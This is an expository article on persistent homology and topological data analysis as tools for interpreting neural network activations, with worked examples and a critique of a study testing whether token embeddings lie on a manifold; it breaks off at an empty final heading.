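# Topological data analysis as a tool for interpreting deep learning models: what it offers and what it cannot show

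## What does topological data analysis compute?

Topological data analysis is a family of methods for describing the shape of a dataset. It borrows from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces it has, whether it contains a loop around a hole, and whether it encloses an empty space. A circle and an ellipse are topologically the same, but a circle and a line segment are different because a circle can't be stretched into a line segment without tearing. Analysts use these ideas to find out whether a set of measurements falls into separate groups, forms a ring, or surrounds an empty region, without first choosing two or three variables to plot.

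The main method is persistent homology, which records pieces, loops and voids across all distance scales. (The other well-known tool, the Mapper algorithm, draws a dataset as a graph of overlapping clusters.) Patrizio Frosini in 1990 and Sergey Barannikov in 1994 worked out parts of persistent homology under other names, and in 1999 Vanessa Robins studied which holes in a set remain at coarser resolutions. In 2002 Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian put the idea into its current form, with an efficient algorithm and a way to plot the result. Gunnar Carlsson and Zomorodian then reworked the theory in algebraic terms, and Carlsson's 2009 survey *Topology and Data* explained it to people who work with data.

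### From a layer to a point cloud

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the resulting list. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. In an image model, a layer may produce a separate activation for each position in the picture, and in a language model it produces one for each token, a word or word fragment that the model reads as a unit.

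If the layer produces 512 numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. Running 1,000 images through the network and recording the layer's activation for each gives a point cloud of 1,000 points. The distance between two points is often the ordinary straight-line distance, but the analyst can choose another. Mémoli and Singhal (2019), in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces*, start from just a finite set and a distance function, without needing coordinates. Everything below uses only the pairwise distances between activations.

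Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that a point cloud has no interesting topology of its own. It is only a set of isolated points. A shape emerges only when we join points that lie close together, and that shape depends on what distance we count as close.

### Points, edges and filled triangles

This construction is built from simplices. A k-simplex is a set of k + 1 points, so a 0-simplex is a single point, a 1-simplex an edge, a 2-simplex a filled triangle and a 3-simplex a solid tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains every face of each of its members. If it contains a filled triangle, for example, it also contains the triangle's three edges and three corners. Mémoli and Singhal give a small example with points numbered 2, 3, 5 and 7, in which 3, 5 and 7 form a filled triangle and 2 stands by itself,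 so the complex has two pieces and no holes.

The Vietoris–Rips complex (Rips complex for short) of a point cloud depends on a chosen distance t. It has an edge between every two points at most t apart, a filled triangle wherever all three edges are present, a solid tetrahedron wherever all six edges are present, and so on in higher dimensions. The edges determine the rest of the complex, and a set of points forms a simplex exactly when no two of them are more than t apart.

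The Čech complex is a stricter alternative to the Rips complex. It puts a ball of radius r around every point and fills in a triangle only if the balls at its three corners have a point in common. The nerve theorem guarantees that the Čech complex has the same holes as the union of the balls. The Rips complex has no such guarantee, but as Beers and colleagues note, it is easier to compute in high dimensions. This makes it preferable for activations, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, though a later example with only six points will show the drawback of using it.

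### A hole is a cycle that bounds nothing

Counting holes takes a little algebra. The simplest version does arithmetic modulo 2, in which anything that occurs twice cancels.

The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, the boundary of a filled triangle is its three edges, and the boundary of a tetrahedron is its four triangular faces. The boundary of a set of simplices is the sum of their boundaries, with duplicates cancelling in pairs. A set with an empty boundary is called a cycle. The four sides ab, bc, cd and da of a square form a cycle because every corner occurs twice and cancels. The path ab, bc is not a cycle, because a and c are left over.

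Every boundary is itself a cycle, but some cycles are not the boundary of anything in the complex, and those are the ones that go round a hole. If filled triangles cover the square, its four sides are the boundary of that covering and there is no hole. If nothing fills it, the same four sides surround one. Two cycles that differ only by a boundary go round the same hole and count once. In symbols, let Z_k be the space of k-dimensional cycles and B_k the space of those that are boundaries. The homology in dimension k is the quotient H_k = Z_k / B_k, and the Betti number β_k is its dimension:

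β_k = dim Z_k − dim B_k.

The empty square frame has one independent cycle and no triangles, so β₁ = 1 − 0 = 1. Adding the diagonal ac gives two independent cycles, the loops around abc and acd, whose sum is the outer frame. Filling both triangles makes the space of boundaries two-dimensional as well, so β₁ = 2 − 2 = 0.

In dimension 0, the formula counts connected pieces. Every point is a cycle, and the two ends of an edge form a boundary. Mémoli and Singhal show that a connected piece with m points contributes m to dim Z₀ and m − 1 to dim B₀, so each piece adds exactly one to the count. β₂ counts voids, which are enclosed empty spaces like the inside of a balloon.

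### Letting the distance grow

The analyst still has to choose t. The complex is a set of separate points when t is very small and a single solid piece when t is very large. Somewhere in between, it may resemble the shape the data came from. Theorems show that a suitable t exists for a good enough sample of a smooth shape, but the right value depends on the shape, which the analyst is trying to find. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) remark in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* that this value can be difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine in practice.

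Persistent homology avoids choosing a single t by using every t. As t grows, the Rips complex never loses a simplex, so each complex sits inside all the later ones. This growing sequence is called a filtration, and it lets one follow a particular hole from one scale to the next. An algebraic theorem, which Beers and colleagues state in the form needed here, guarantees that the whole history splits in exactly one way into intervals. Each interval has a birth, the distance at which a hole appears, and a death, the distance at which the hole is filled. A barcode shows the intervals as horizontal bars, while a persistence diagram shows each interval as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. The persistence of a hole is its death minus its birth. Since the complex changes only when t reaches the distance between two points, every finite endpoint in a Rips barcode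 is either 0 or a pairwise distance.

Small cases can be worked out by hand, by adding the simplices in order of size and noting what each one does. A new edge either merges two pieces or, if its ends already belong to the same piece, closes a loop. A new triangle either fills a loop or encloses a void. In general, a new simplex either creates a hole of its own dimension or destroys one of the dimension below. If it could destroy either of two holes, the convention is that it destroys the newer one.

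Take the corners a, b, c, d of a square with side 1. Four of the six distances equal 1, and the two diagonals have length √2, about 1.414. Until t reaches 1 there are four separate pieces. At 1 the sides arrive. Three of them, ab, bc and cd, each merge two pieces, so three pieces die. The fourth, da, joins corners that are already connected and closes a loop. At 1.414 both diagonals arrive, and since every possible edge is now present, all four triangles and the tetrahedron come with them. Triangles abc and acd together have the frame as their boundary, so the loop dies. Whatever other holes the new simplices create, they fill at the same instant, and bars of length zero do not count. The barcode is:

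- dimension 0: three bars from 0 to 1, and one from 0 that never ends
- dimension 1: one bar from 1 to 1.414

The endless bar is there for every point cloud, because one piece always remains.

Software does the same bookkeeping with a matrix that lists the boundary of every simplex. In the worst case, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices, which grows quickly with the number of points. A set of 1,000 points can have 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra. Finding loops requires the triangles, and finding voids requires the tetrahedra as well. Analysts with a large set of activations therefore usually work on a sample and look for nothing of higher dimension than loops or voids.

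### Six points on a circle

People usually read a barcode by attributing short bars to sampling noise and treating long ones as features of the underlying shape. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) describes this as the idea behind persistence, then works through the case of a circle, where the correct answer is known to be one piece, one loop and nothing else.

Six points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 form a regular hexagon. Neighbours are 1 apart, points two steps apart are √3 (about 1.732) apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. If two points are connected once t reaches the distance between them, all six sides of the hexagon appear at t = 1. If the sides are added one at a time, the first five join the points into a single piece, and the sixth closes a loop that corresponds to the original circle.

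At t = 1.732 six more edges appear, so every point is now joined to every other except the one opposite. Any three points with no two opposite form a triangle. Each triangle therefore takes one point from each of the three opposite pairs, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triangles. There are no tetrahedra, because any four points must include both members of an opposite pair. The triangles fill the loop, and the complex, with six corners, twelve edges and eight triangles, is the surface of an octahedron with a void inside.

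The complex can contain a void, even though six points in a plane cannot enclose a volume, because it records only which points are close to each other and not that they lie in a plane. Two of its triangles are large, one joining the odd-numbered points and the other the even-numbered points. Drawn in the plane, they overlap to form a six-pointed star, but they share no corners, so in the complex they are as separate as the top and bottom of a box. The six thinner triangles form the wall between them. At t = 2 the opposite pairs connect, the complex fills in completely and the void disappears.

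| Distance t | Edges | Triangles | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Voids (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.732 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.732 to 2 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and above | 15 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the barcode has a loop of persistence 0.732 and a void of persistence 0.268. The circle has no void, and the void's bar comes from the rule for filling in triangles. It would not exist with a Čech complex in the plane, because a union of discs in a plane cannot enclose a void. The octahedron is one case of a general pattern. *Vietoris-Rips complexes of torus grids* (2025) proves that joining each of 2n points to all but one of the others yields the surface of the n-dimensional version of the octahedron, which is a sphere of dimension n − 1.

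False holes can appear even when the sample is not sparse. Adamaszek and Adams prove that the complex of the complete circle, which has infinitely many points, turns into a sphere of dimension 3, then 5, then 7, and so on as t grows, until it collapses into something with no holes. Their formula for evenly spaced points also shows what happens in denser samples. With 60 points, the loop appears much earlier, at about 0.105, and still dies at 1.732, when nineteen voids appear. All of the voids die at about 1.782. The false bars are therefore shorter but more numerous in the denser sample. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) goes further and constructs arbitrarily dense samples of a polygon whose Rips complex, at a suitable distance, has almost any chosen number of even-dimensional holes.

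This does not discredit the loop, which lasted nearly three times as long as the void in the six-point example. For a smooth shape, there is a range of small distances at which a dense sample has exactly the right holes. At larger distances, holes can appear that the shape does not have, and a barcode includes those distances too. A bar in dimension 2 or higher therefore needs further argument before it can be interpreted as a fact about the data.

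### In dimension 0 the barcode is a clustering

The bars for connected pieces are much simpler. Each point has a bar that starts at 0, and one of these bars never ends. The others end as edges are added in order of length, from shortest to longest. An edge between two pieces merges them and ends one bar, while an edge within a piece leaves the number of pieces unchanged. Kruskal's method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the network of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length, goes through the edges in the same order and accepts those that join two pieces. The edges that end a bar are therefore the edges of the tree.

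Beers and colleagues prove that the finite deaths in dimension 0 are exactly the edge lengths of any minimum spanning tree, repetitions included, so n points yield n − 1 finite bars. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) states the same fact and adds that these deaths are also the merge distances of single-linkage hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest members.

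Mémoli and Singhal use three points with distances 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Single linkage merges the first two at 0.4 and adds the third at 0.6. The finite bars in dimension 0 run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 0.6, so their lengths match the edges of the minimum spanning tree. The longest side does not affect these bars. It also creates no bar in dimension 1, because the triangle fills in as soon as its third edge appears.

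The 0-dimensional part of the barcode contains less information than single-linkage clustering. The clustering's tree diagram shows which points merged at each step, while the bars record only the distances at which merges happened. The bars also share the best-known weakness of single linkage, that a thin trail of intermediate points can join two groups that are otherwise far apart. They don't record how the points are arranged, either. Four points in a straight line, each 1 from the next, have the same three finite bars as the corners of the unit square, and the two barcodes differ only in dimension 1, where the square has a loop. So any finding about a neural network that rests on 0-dimensional bars alone is a finding about a minimum spanning tree, whose length equals the total length of the finite bars.

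Some authors index the Rips complex by edge length, as here, and others by the radius of balls around the points, which is half the edge length. Beers and colleagues use the radius, so the three bars of the unit square die at 0.5 under their convention. Numbers from two studies can differ by a factor of two solely because of this choice.

### How far apart are two barcodes?

Comparing two barcodes means matching their bars. Each bar pairs with either a bar in the other barcode or a point on the diagonal of the persistence diagram, where birth equals death and a bar has length zero. The distance between two paired bars is the larger of the difference in their births and the difference in their deaths. The distance from a bar to the diagonal is half the bar's length, because each endpoint must move that far for the two to meet.

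The bottleneck distance looks only at the most expensive pair in a matching, and takes the matching that makes this worst cost as small as possible. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) has the formula, with γ running over all matchings and a over the points of the first diagram:

d_B = min over γ of max over a of ‖a − γ(a)‖_∞.

*Effective data reduction algorithm for topological data analysis* (2023) says less formally that two barcodes are close if, ignoring the short bars, the ends of the matching long bars nearly agree. The Wasserstein distance uses all the matched pairs instead of only the pair that is farthest apart. For a chosen power p, it raises the distance between each pair to that power, adds the results, takes the p-th root and minimises over matchings. As p tends to infinity, it approaches the bottleneck distance.

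The square and the hexagon show how the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances differ. In dimension 0, the square has three finite bars from 0 to 1 and the hexagon has five. Three pairs match exactly, and each of the two unmatched bars counts as a distance of 0.5. The bottleneck distance is the largest of these, 0.5, and the Wasserstein distance with p = 1 is their sum, 1. If the second figure had a hundred unmatched bars of that length, the bottleneck distance would still be 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance would be 50. In dimension 1, each figure has one loop. Both loops begin at 1 and their deaths differ by 0.318, so both distances are 0.318.

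With a distance between barcodes in hand, it is possible to state the result that gives the method most of its mathematical standing, the stability theorem. It also needs a distance between point clouds. Pair up two clouds so that every point of each has at least one partner in the other. The distortion of the pairing is the largest amount by which any distance between two points differs from the distance between their partners. Half of the smallest distortion that any pairing achieves is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH. It compares shapes and ignores position, so a cloud and its mirror image are at distance zero. For Rips complexes indexed by edge length, the theorem that Chazal and colleagues prove reads

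d_B(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2 · d_GH(X, Y)

in every dimension, for finite clouds and for a large class of infinite ones too. They note that the constant cannot be improved. Two points 1 apart and two points 1.2 apart show why: the distortion is 0.2, so the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is 0.1, and the finite bars, from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 1.2, lie 0.2 apart.

Suppose measurement error moves each corner of the unit square by at most δ. The distance between any two corners then changes by at most 2δ, so by the theorem each end of any matched bar also moves by at most 2δ. The loop has persistence 0.414, and removing it would require at least one end of its bar to move by half of that, 0.207. Some loop must therefore survive as long as δ stays below about 0.10.

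A bar that is stable under this guarantee may still be an artefact. The hexagon's false void, for example, survives any error below about 0.067. The theorem also doesn't help much against a single stray point. If a seventh point is added at the centre of the hexagon, it is 1 away from all the others, so at t = 1 it forms a filled triangle with every side, and the loop never appears. When noise enters hundreds of coordinates at once, every distance may change a great deal, and the bound then still holds but is nearly useless.

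The converse of the guarantee also fails, because very different clouds may have the same barcode. For example, the triangle with sides 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 has the same bars as the triangle with sides 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Beers and colleagues show that, except for special arrangements, if n points in d dimensions have a barcode with k distinct finite endpoints, the clouds with that barcode form a set of at least nd − k + 1 dimensions. For a triangle in the plane, with endpoints 0, 0.4 and 0.6, this is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Three of those dimensions come from sliding and turning the triangle, and the fourth is the angle between the two short sides, which the barcode does not determine. They also find that the barcode does determine the cloud, up to moving it about, when the edges whose lengths occur as endpoints form a framework so rigid that no other arrangement of the points has the same edge lengths.

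### From a barcode to a vector

Barcodes are hard to use in ordinary statistics because they vary in length, and there is no obvious way to average two of them or to give one to a classifier that expects a fixed list of numbers. Most applications therefore summarize the barcode separately for each dimension. The simplest summaries are the number of bars, the longest persistence, the total persistence, and the means and standard deviations of births and deaths. The Betti curve, which lists β_k at a fixed series of distances, is somewhat more detailed. The last three columns of the hexagon's table are three such curves.

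Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total persistence is spread over the bars. For finite bars of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, with sum L, it is −Σ (ℓᵢ/L) log(ℓᵢ/L). It is near zero when one bar dominates and highest when all bars have equal length. A persistence landscape starts with a tent over each bar, with height min(t − birth, death − t) at distance t. Its first function gives the height of the highest tent at each t, its second gives the second highest, and so on. The square's loop becomes one tent with a peak of 0.207 at t = 1.207. Sampling a landscape at fixed distances gives a list of numbers of fixed length.

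For the two examples a short summary might look like this:

| Summary | Square | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Total finite persistence, dimension 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Persistent entropy of those bars | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| Longest loop | 0.414 | 0.732 |
| Longest void | 0 | 0.268 |

The first two rows depend more on the number of points than on shape. Any ring of n evenly spaced points gives n − 1 equal bars and an entropy of log(n − 1), so comparing two sets of activations makes sense only if both have the same number of points. Doubling every activation doubles the length of every bar but does not change the entropy. An analyst comparing layers whose activations differ in overall size has to decide whether to divide that size out first, and the decision can change the result.

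More elaborate summaries also depend on the minimum spanning tree in dimension 0. The main theorem of *Persistence landscape velocity* gives the rate at which a persistence landscape changes as a parameter of the data varies. In dimension 0, the formula contains only the sorted edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree and their rates of change.

Such a summary also doesn't show which activations lie on a loop. Finding them requires choosing a cycle in the complex, and the choice is not unique because any two cycles that differ by a boundary represent the same hole.

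## Why apply it to a neural network, and what does that assume?

Most methods for interpreting activations look for directions. A direction assigns a weight to each coordinate of an activation, and the weighted sum of the coordinates is a single number that may track a concept, such as whether a sentence is about the past. Topological methods look for shapes that many activations form, such as a ring or a set of separate clumps. Whether this is worth doing depends on how models store information and on several assumptions an analyst must make before a finite table of numbers can count as evidence about a shape.

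### The case for topology

Two training runs of the same network, or a clean and a noisy copy of the same picture, may produce slightly different activations but the same answer. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* that topological summaries are suited to ignoring such differences while keeping the structure that matters, because they are compact and robust to noise.

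A barcode also does not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a cloud of activations changes the coordinates but not the distances, so the barcode stays the same. This is useful because a layer's natural axes, its individual neurons, are hard to interpret. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature at once. The barcode also covers all distance scales, and by the stability theorem, small changes in the distances change it only slightly.

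The argument most relevant to interpretability concerns curved structure. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle. Projecting them onto the direction from July to January gives February and December the same value, and March and November too. Every other direction also gives distant parts of the circle the same value. Two directions are enough, because a flat circle lies in a plane, and an ordinary plot of that plane would show it. Persistent homology is more useful when a loop bends through many dimensions, so that no plane contains it and an analyst wouldn't know what to plot.

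The most popular tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. According to Sharkey and colleagues, one limitation of sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is that it "leaves feature geometry unexplained". It treats the features as an unordered collection, yet their arrangement in space seems to reflect what they mean and do. The review leaves open how much this matters. Current approaches may have a fundamental problem if understanding a network requires the position of every feature relative to all the others, but an unordered collection may be good enough if only the relations between close neighbours count.

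Topologists saw this as an opportunity. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay replying to a post by Apollo Research's interpretability team, argues that geometry and topology are useful ways to organise features, and presents Mapper graphs of SAE features from a small language model. It also concedes that analysing a language model's "raw" weights or activations yields limited insight without an SAE. The essay reports no experiment to support this, but the concession is significant because it comes from proponents of the method, and much of the research applies persistent homology to raw activations.

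### Which vectors, from which inputs?

A convolutional layer, the main component of many image models, produces a vector at every position of a grid laid over the image. If it produces 64 numbers at each of 32 × 32 positions, one image gives 1,024 vectors and 50,000 images give 51.2 million. To reduce this number, Purvine and colleagues keep only the longest vector from each image when they compute persistent homology. For Mapper graphs, they try a random position, every position, and the positions that correspond mostly to the foreground or mostly to the background. Other methods for comparing layers join all the vectors from an image into one, which would have 65,536 numbers in this example, and so get a different point cloud from the same layer.

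Keeping only the longest vector from each image can create a shape by itself. Suppose a layer produces two numbers at each position, and over many images these pairs spread evenly across a disc, which has no hole. Among 1,024 points drawn at random from a disc, the one farthest from the centre almost always lies very close to the rim. This selection therefore turns the disc into a ring, and the barcode shows a long bar for a loop that the layer's activations as a whole don't have.

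Analysts of language models often keep only the activation at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only this activation can depend on the whole text, which is a good reason to use it. But the resulting cloud describes only the final positions, and the layer's activations may be organised differently at other positions.

The inputs matter just as much. Photographs of a chair as it turns through a full circle might produce a ring of activations. Photographs of the same chair turning through half a circle would produce an arc, which has no loop, and you can't tell from the barcode alone whether the model has no ring or the photographs covered only half of it. Even a few missing views delay the loop's birth and shorten its bar, because the loop appears only when the distance t is large enough to bridge the widest gap.

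### Which distance?

Topological summaries based on straight-line distance do not change when the activations are rotated, but they can change when the activations are stretched. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every activation in one layer by 3, then divide by 3 the weights that the next layer applies to that coordinate. The network's outputs are unchanged, but four activations that sat at the corners of a unit square now sit at the corners of a 3-by-1 rectangle. Their loop used to last from distance 1 to 1.414 and now lasts from 3 to 3.162, which is less than half as long even though no distance has shrunk. Straight-line distance therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, even when that scaling does not affect the outputs.

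Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. One topological study of SAE features used cosine similarity, which is a reasonable choice for language models because most of them rescale each activation to a standard size before using it. But ignoring length can merge separate shapes. For example, two rings of different sizes centred on the origin form two loops, but under cosine distance they become one, because every point on the inner ring lies in the same direction as a point on the outer ring.

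A third option is to link each activation to its nearest neighbours and measure distance as the shortest route along the links. In a cloud shaped like the letter C, the tips are close together in a straight line but far apart along the links. Straight-line distance therefore produces a loop once t is large enough to bridge the gap, while distance along the links produces none unless a stray link crosses it. The right measure depends on whether the network treats inputs at the two tips as similar, and the cloud doesn't contain that information.

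Straight-line distance can produce two kinds of loops, even from perfect data. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) gives the example of the Trott curve, which is four separate ovals in a plane. At short distances its barcode has four loops, one for each oval. At longer distances another loop appears because the ovals are arranged in a ring. If the points were activations and the ovals were four categories, the small loops would describe variation within a category and the large one how the categories are arranged.

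### How many points reveal a shape?

All these choices are made on the assumption that the cloud is a sample from some underlying space. The usual form is the manifold hypothesis, that the data lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. The motivation is that the systems that generate natural data may have far fewer degrees of freedom than the data have coordinates. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, start from this intuition and prove the standard theorem about when a sample has the same holes as the manifold it came from.

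The theorem depends on the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is the same distance from every point on it. Two parallel sheets a distance 1 apart have reach 0.5, because a point halfway between them is equally close to both. Sharp bends and places where the manifold nearly touches itself therefore make the reach small. A flat plane has infinite reach, and *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* gives two crossing lines as an example with reach zero.

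The geometric part of the theorem says that if every point of the manifold is within about 0.39 times the reach of a sample point, then balls of a suitable size around the sample points together have exactly the manifold's holes. This guarantee covers the Čech complex, but not the Rips complex that most analyses of activations use. *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) raises the limit to 2 − √2, about 0.59, and shows that no higher limit holds in general for manifolds of dimension two or more. Six evenly spaced points on a circle are just enough to meet this limit, because every point of the circle is then within about 0.52 times the radius, which is the circle's reach, of a sample point. If the sample points may also lie off the manifold by as much as the sampling distance, the limit falls to about 0.17.

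Random samples leave gaps, so they need many more points. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* restates the result for manifolds of up to 17 dimensions. Let d be the dimension, ν the volume, τ the reach and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The sample is large enough if its size m satisfies

m > β · (log β + d + log(1/δ)), where β = 16^d · ν / τ^d.

For a 4-dimensional manifold with reach 1 and volume 1,000, a 90% guarantee requires more than 1,592,570,365 points. The formula also assumes that the points are spread uniformly over the manifold, which real data rarely are.

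The formula gives a sample size that is always sufficient, but a smaller sample often works. For the circle it gives 796 random points, far more than are needed to see a ring. But the proof's caution explains only part of the growth with dimension. A grid with spacing 0.1 on a unit cube of dimension k needs about 10^k points, whatever method analyses them. The table compares this number with the formula's requirement for a sphere of radius 1 (a circle in dimension 1).

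| Intrinsic dimension | Grid at spacing 0.1 on a unit cube | Random points for a 90% guarantee on a unit sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 796 |
| 2 | 100 | about 39,800 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 1.34 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 35.6 million |

These spheres all have reach 1. Halving the reach while keeping the volume the same multiplies β by 2^d, which is 16 in dimension 4.

The length of the activation vectors matters much less. Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data*, study the harder task of reconstructing the manifold itself. The sample their method needs grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension but almost linearly with the number of coordinates. *Convergence of the Reach for a Sequence of Gaussian-Embedded Manifolds* (2015) supports a similar conclusion for manifolds placed randomly in high-dimensional space, where the part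 of the required sample size that depends on reach hardly depends on the surrounding dimension. So analysing a layer with 4,096 numbers per activation is not hopeless if the activations vary in only two or three independent ways.

Later results relax some of the theorem's conditions. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) covers several kinds of noise, including cases where some points lie far from the manifold and the analyst has to clean the sample first. *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points* (Mirzaie, 2025) extends the guarantee to manifolds inside curved spaces, such as the sphere that activations lie on after an analyst scales them to length 1.

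An analyst still needs to know something about the reach. It can be estimated from a sample, but the manifold may fold more tightly between the sample points than the estimate allows. *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) points out that without some control over the local geometry, a one-dimensional curve could be so interwoven that it looks like a manifold of two or more dimensions. Nobody has a proven lower bound on the reach for a layer of a trained network, so the theorem gives sufficient conditions but does not certify any particular barcode.

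### A test on token embeddings

The manifold hypothesis has consequences that may not hold in real data. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the hypothesis on the vectors that language models use as input. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token. The same embedding goes into the first layer whenever the token occurs, regardless of the surrounding words.

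The test counts a point's neighbours, meaning the sample points inside a small ball around it. Doubling the ball's radius doubles the count on a curve, multiplies it by 4 on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^k on a manifold of dimension k. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius therefore gives a straight line with slope k, as long as the radius stays small relative to the reach. A bend in the line is evidence against a manifold with that reach.

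Robinson and colleagues also test a looser hypothesis that allows the data to have some thickness. In a long, narrow strip of paper, the count grows like an area until the ball is as wide as the strip, and then like a length, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. They call a space a fibre bundle if it combines a large-scale shape with small-scale variation of the same dimension everywhere. They prove that in such a space the slope can fall as the radius grows but can't rise.

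For each token, they test for changes in slope at a significance level of 0.001. They reject the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly, and also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis if the change is an increase. They test for increases separately at smaller and larger radii. They ran the tests on four older open models: GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

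| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Median local dimension, smaller radii | Median local dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four embeddings is a manifold overall, based on the rejections and the wide spread of local dimensions within each model. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but differ in which tokens the test rejects, so the irregularities come at least partly from training. Many of the rejected tokens are fragments or can only begin a word. Several of the tokens for which the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis have more than one meaning or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", and "aunder" becomes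 "launder" with one more letter. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with such tokens will give less stable responses, but they leave testing this to future work.

Rejections are rare, at about 0.14% of GPT-2's tokens. If each token were tested once at the 0.001 level without correction, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections for GPT-2, 32 each for Llemma and Mistral, and 50 for Pythia, not far below the actual counts. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers all the tokens in a model, chance explains almost none of the rejections. If it covers only the comparisons at a single token, a stricter standard is appropriate. Dividing a 0.05 level by the number of tokens leaves two rejections in GPT-2, three in Llemma, and one each in Mistral and Pythia, so every model still has at least one token where the slope changes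 more than chance would explain. The test cannot confirm that the remaining tokens lie on a manifold, because failing to reject a hypothesis is not evidence for it.

The local dimension estimates also need care. Near the token "#" in GPT-2, the tests reject nothing and the slope is about 53. On a manifold of dimension 53, the number of neighbours grows as the 53rd power of the radius, so a 23% increase in radius is enough to go from one neighbour to GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The estimate therefore comes from a narrow band of distances, and at GPT-2's median dimension of 389 the band is under 3%. For Llemma at smaller radii, at least three quarters of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 4,096. This is exactly the number of coordinates, so it looks more like the method's upper limit than a property of the tokens. The overall conclusion depends partly on the wide spread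 of dimensions, which is hard to separate from errors of this kind.

A strongly curved manifold can also cause a rejection. The predicted straight line holds only below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, strong curvature would trigger the test. They acknowledge that the result shows either a violation of the hypothesis or high curvature, and they regard both as bad for stability. The difference matters for homology because the sampling theorem still applies to a strongly curved manifold if the sample is dense enough, but not to a space with a crossing point.

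A barcode can also be meaningful when the underlying set isn't a manifold. Attali and colleagues prove their guarantee for any set with positive reach, including sets whose dimension varies from place to place. For example, a filled disc with a separate curve beside it isn't a manifold of any single dimension, but a dense enough sample reveals its holes.

### From embeddings to later layers

Most topological studies of language models analyse activations from later layers, where the vector for a token depends on its context. Robinson and colleagues test only the input embeddings, although their method would work on any cloud of points. They do argue mathematically that context doesn't remove irregularities, because if the space of single tokens is not a manifold, the space of sequences can't be a manifold for every length. Their proof relies on a lemma that if X and the product X × Y are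 both manifolds, Y must be one too. This is false for topological spaces in general. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing found a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are exotic, and the conclusion may still hold for token embeddings, but it would need a different proof. The argument also treats sequences as input embeddings placed side by side, before any layer has combined them.

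A second theorem connects the embeddings to the model's output. Suppose the embeddings lie inside a manifold of dimension d, each has ℓ coordinates, and the model can read w tokens. If someone collects more than 2wd/ℓ but at most w tokens of output, then for a typical choice of transformer (the architecture of these language models), that output contains a faithful topological copy of the input space. With the median dimensions at smaller radii, Mistral needs 97 tokens of output and Pythia needs 217, so both meet the condition. GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than the 1,024 it can read. With the dimensions from larger radii, all four models meet the condition.

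A faithful topological copy preserves crossing points and changes of dimension, but not curvature. The theorem therefore carries an irregularity through to the output only if it is more than a sharp bend, and the test can't tell sharp bends from other irregularities. "Typical" also refers to almost all possible transformers, and training does not pick one at random. Finding out whether the activations in a middle layer lie on a manifold requires measuring those activations.

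### What homology ignores

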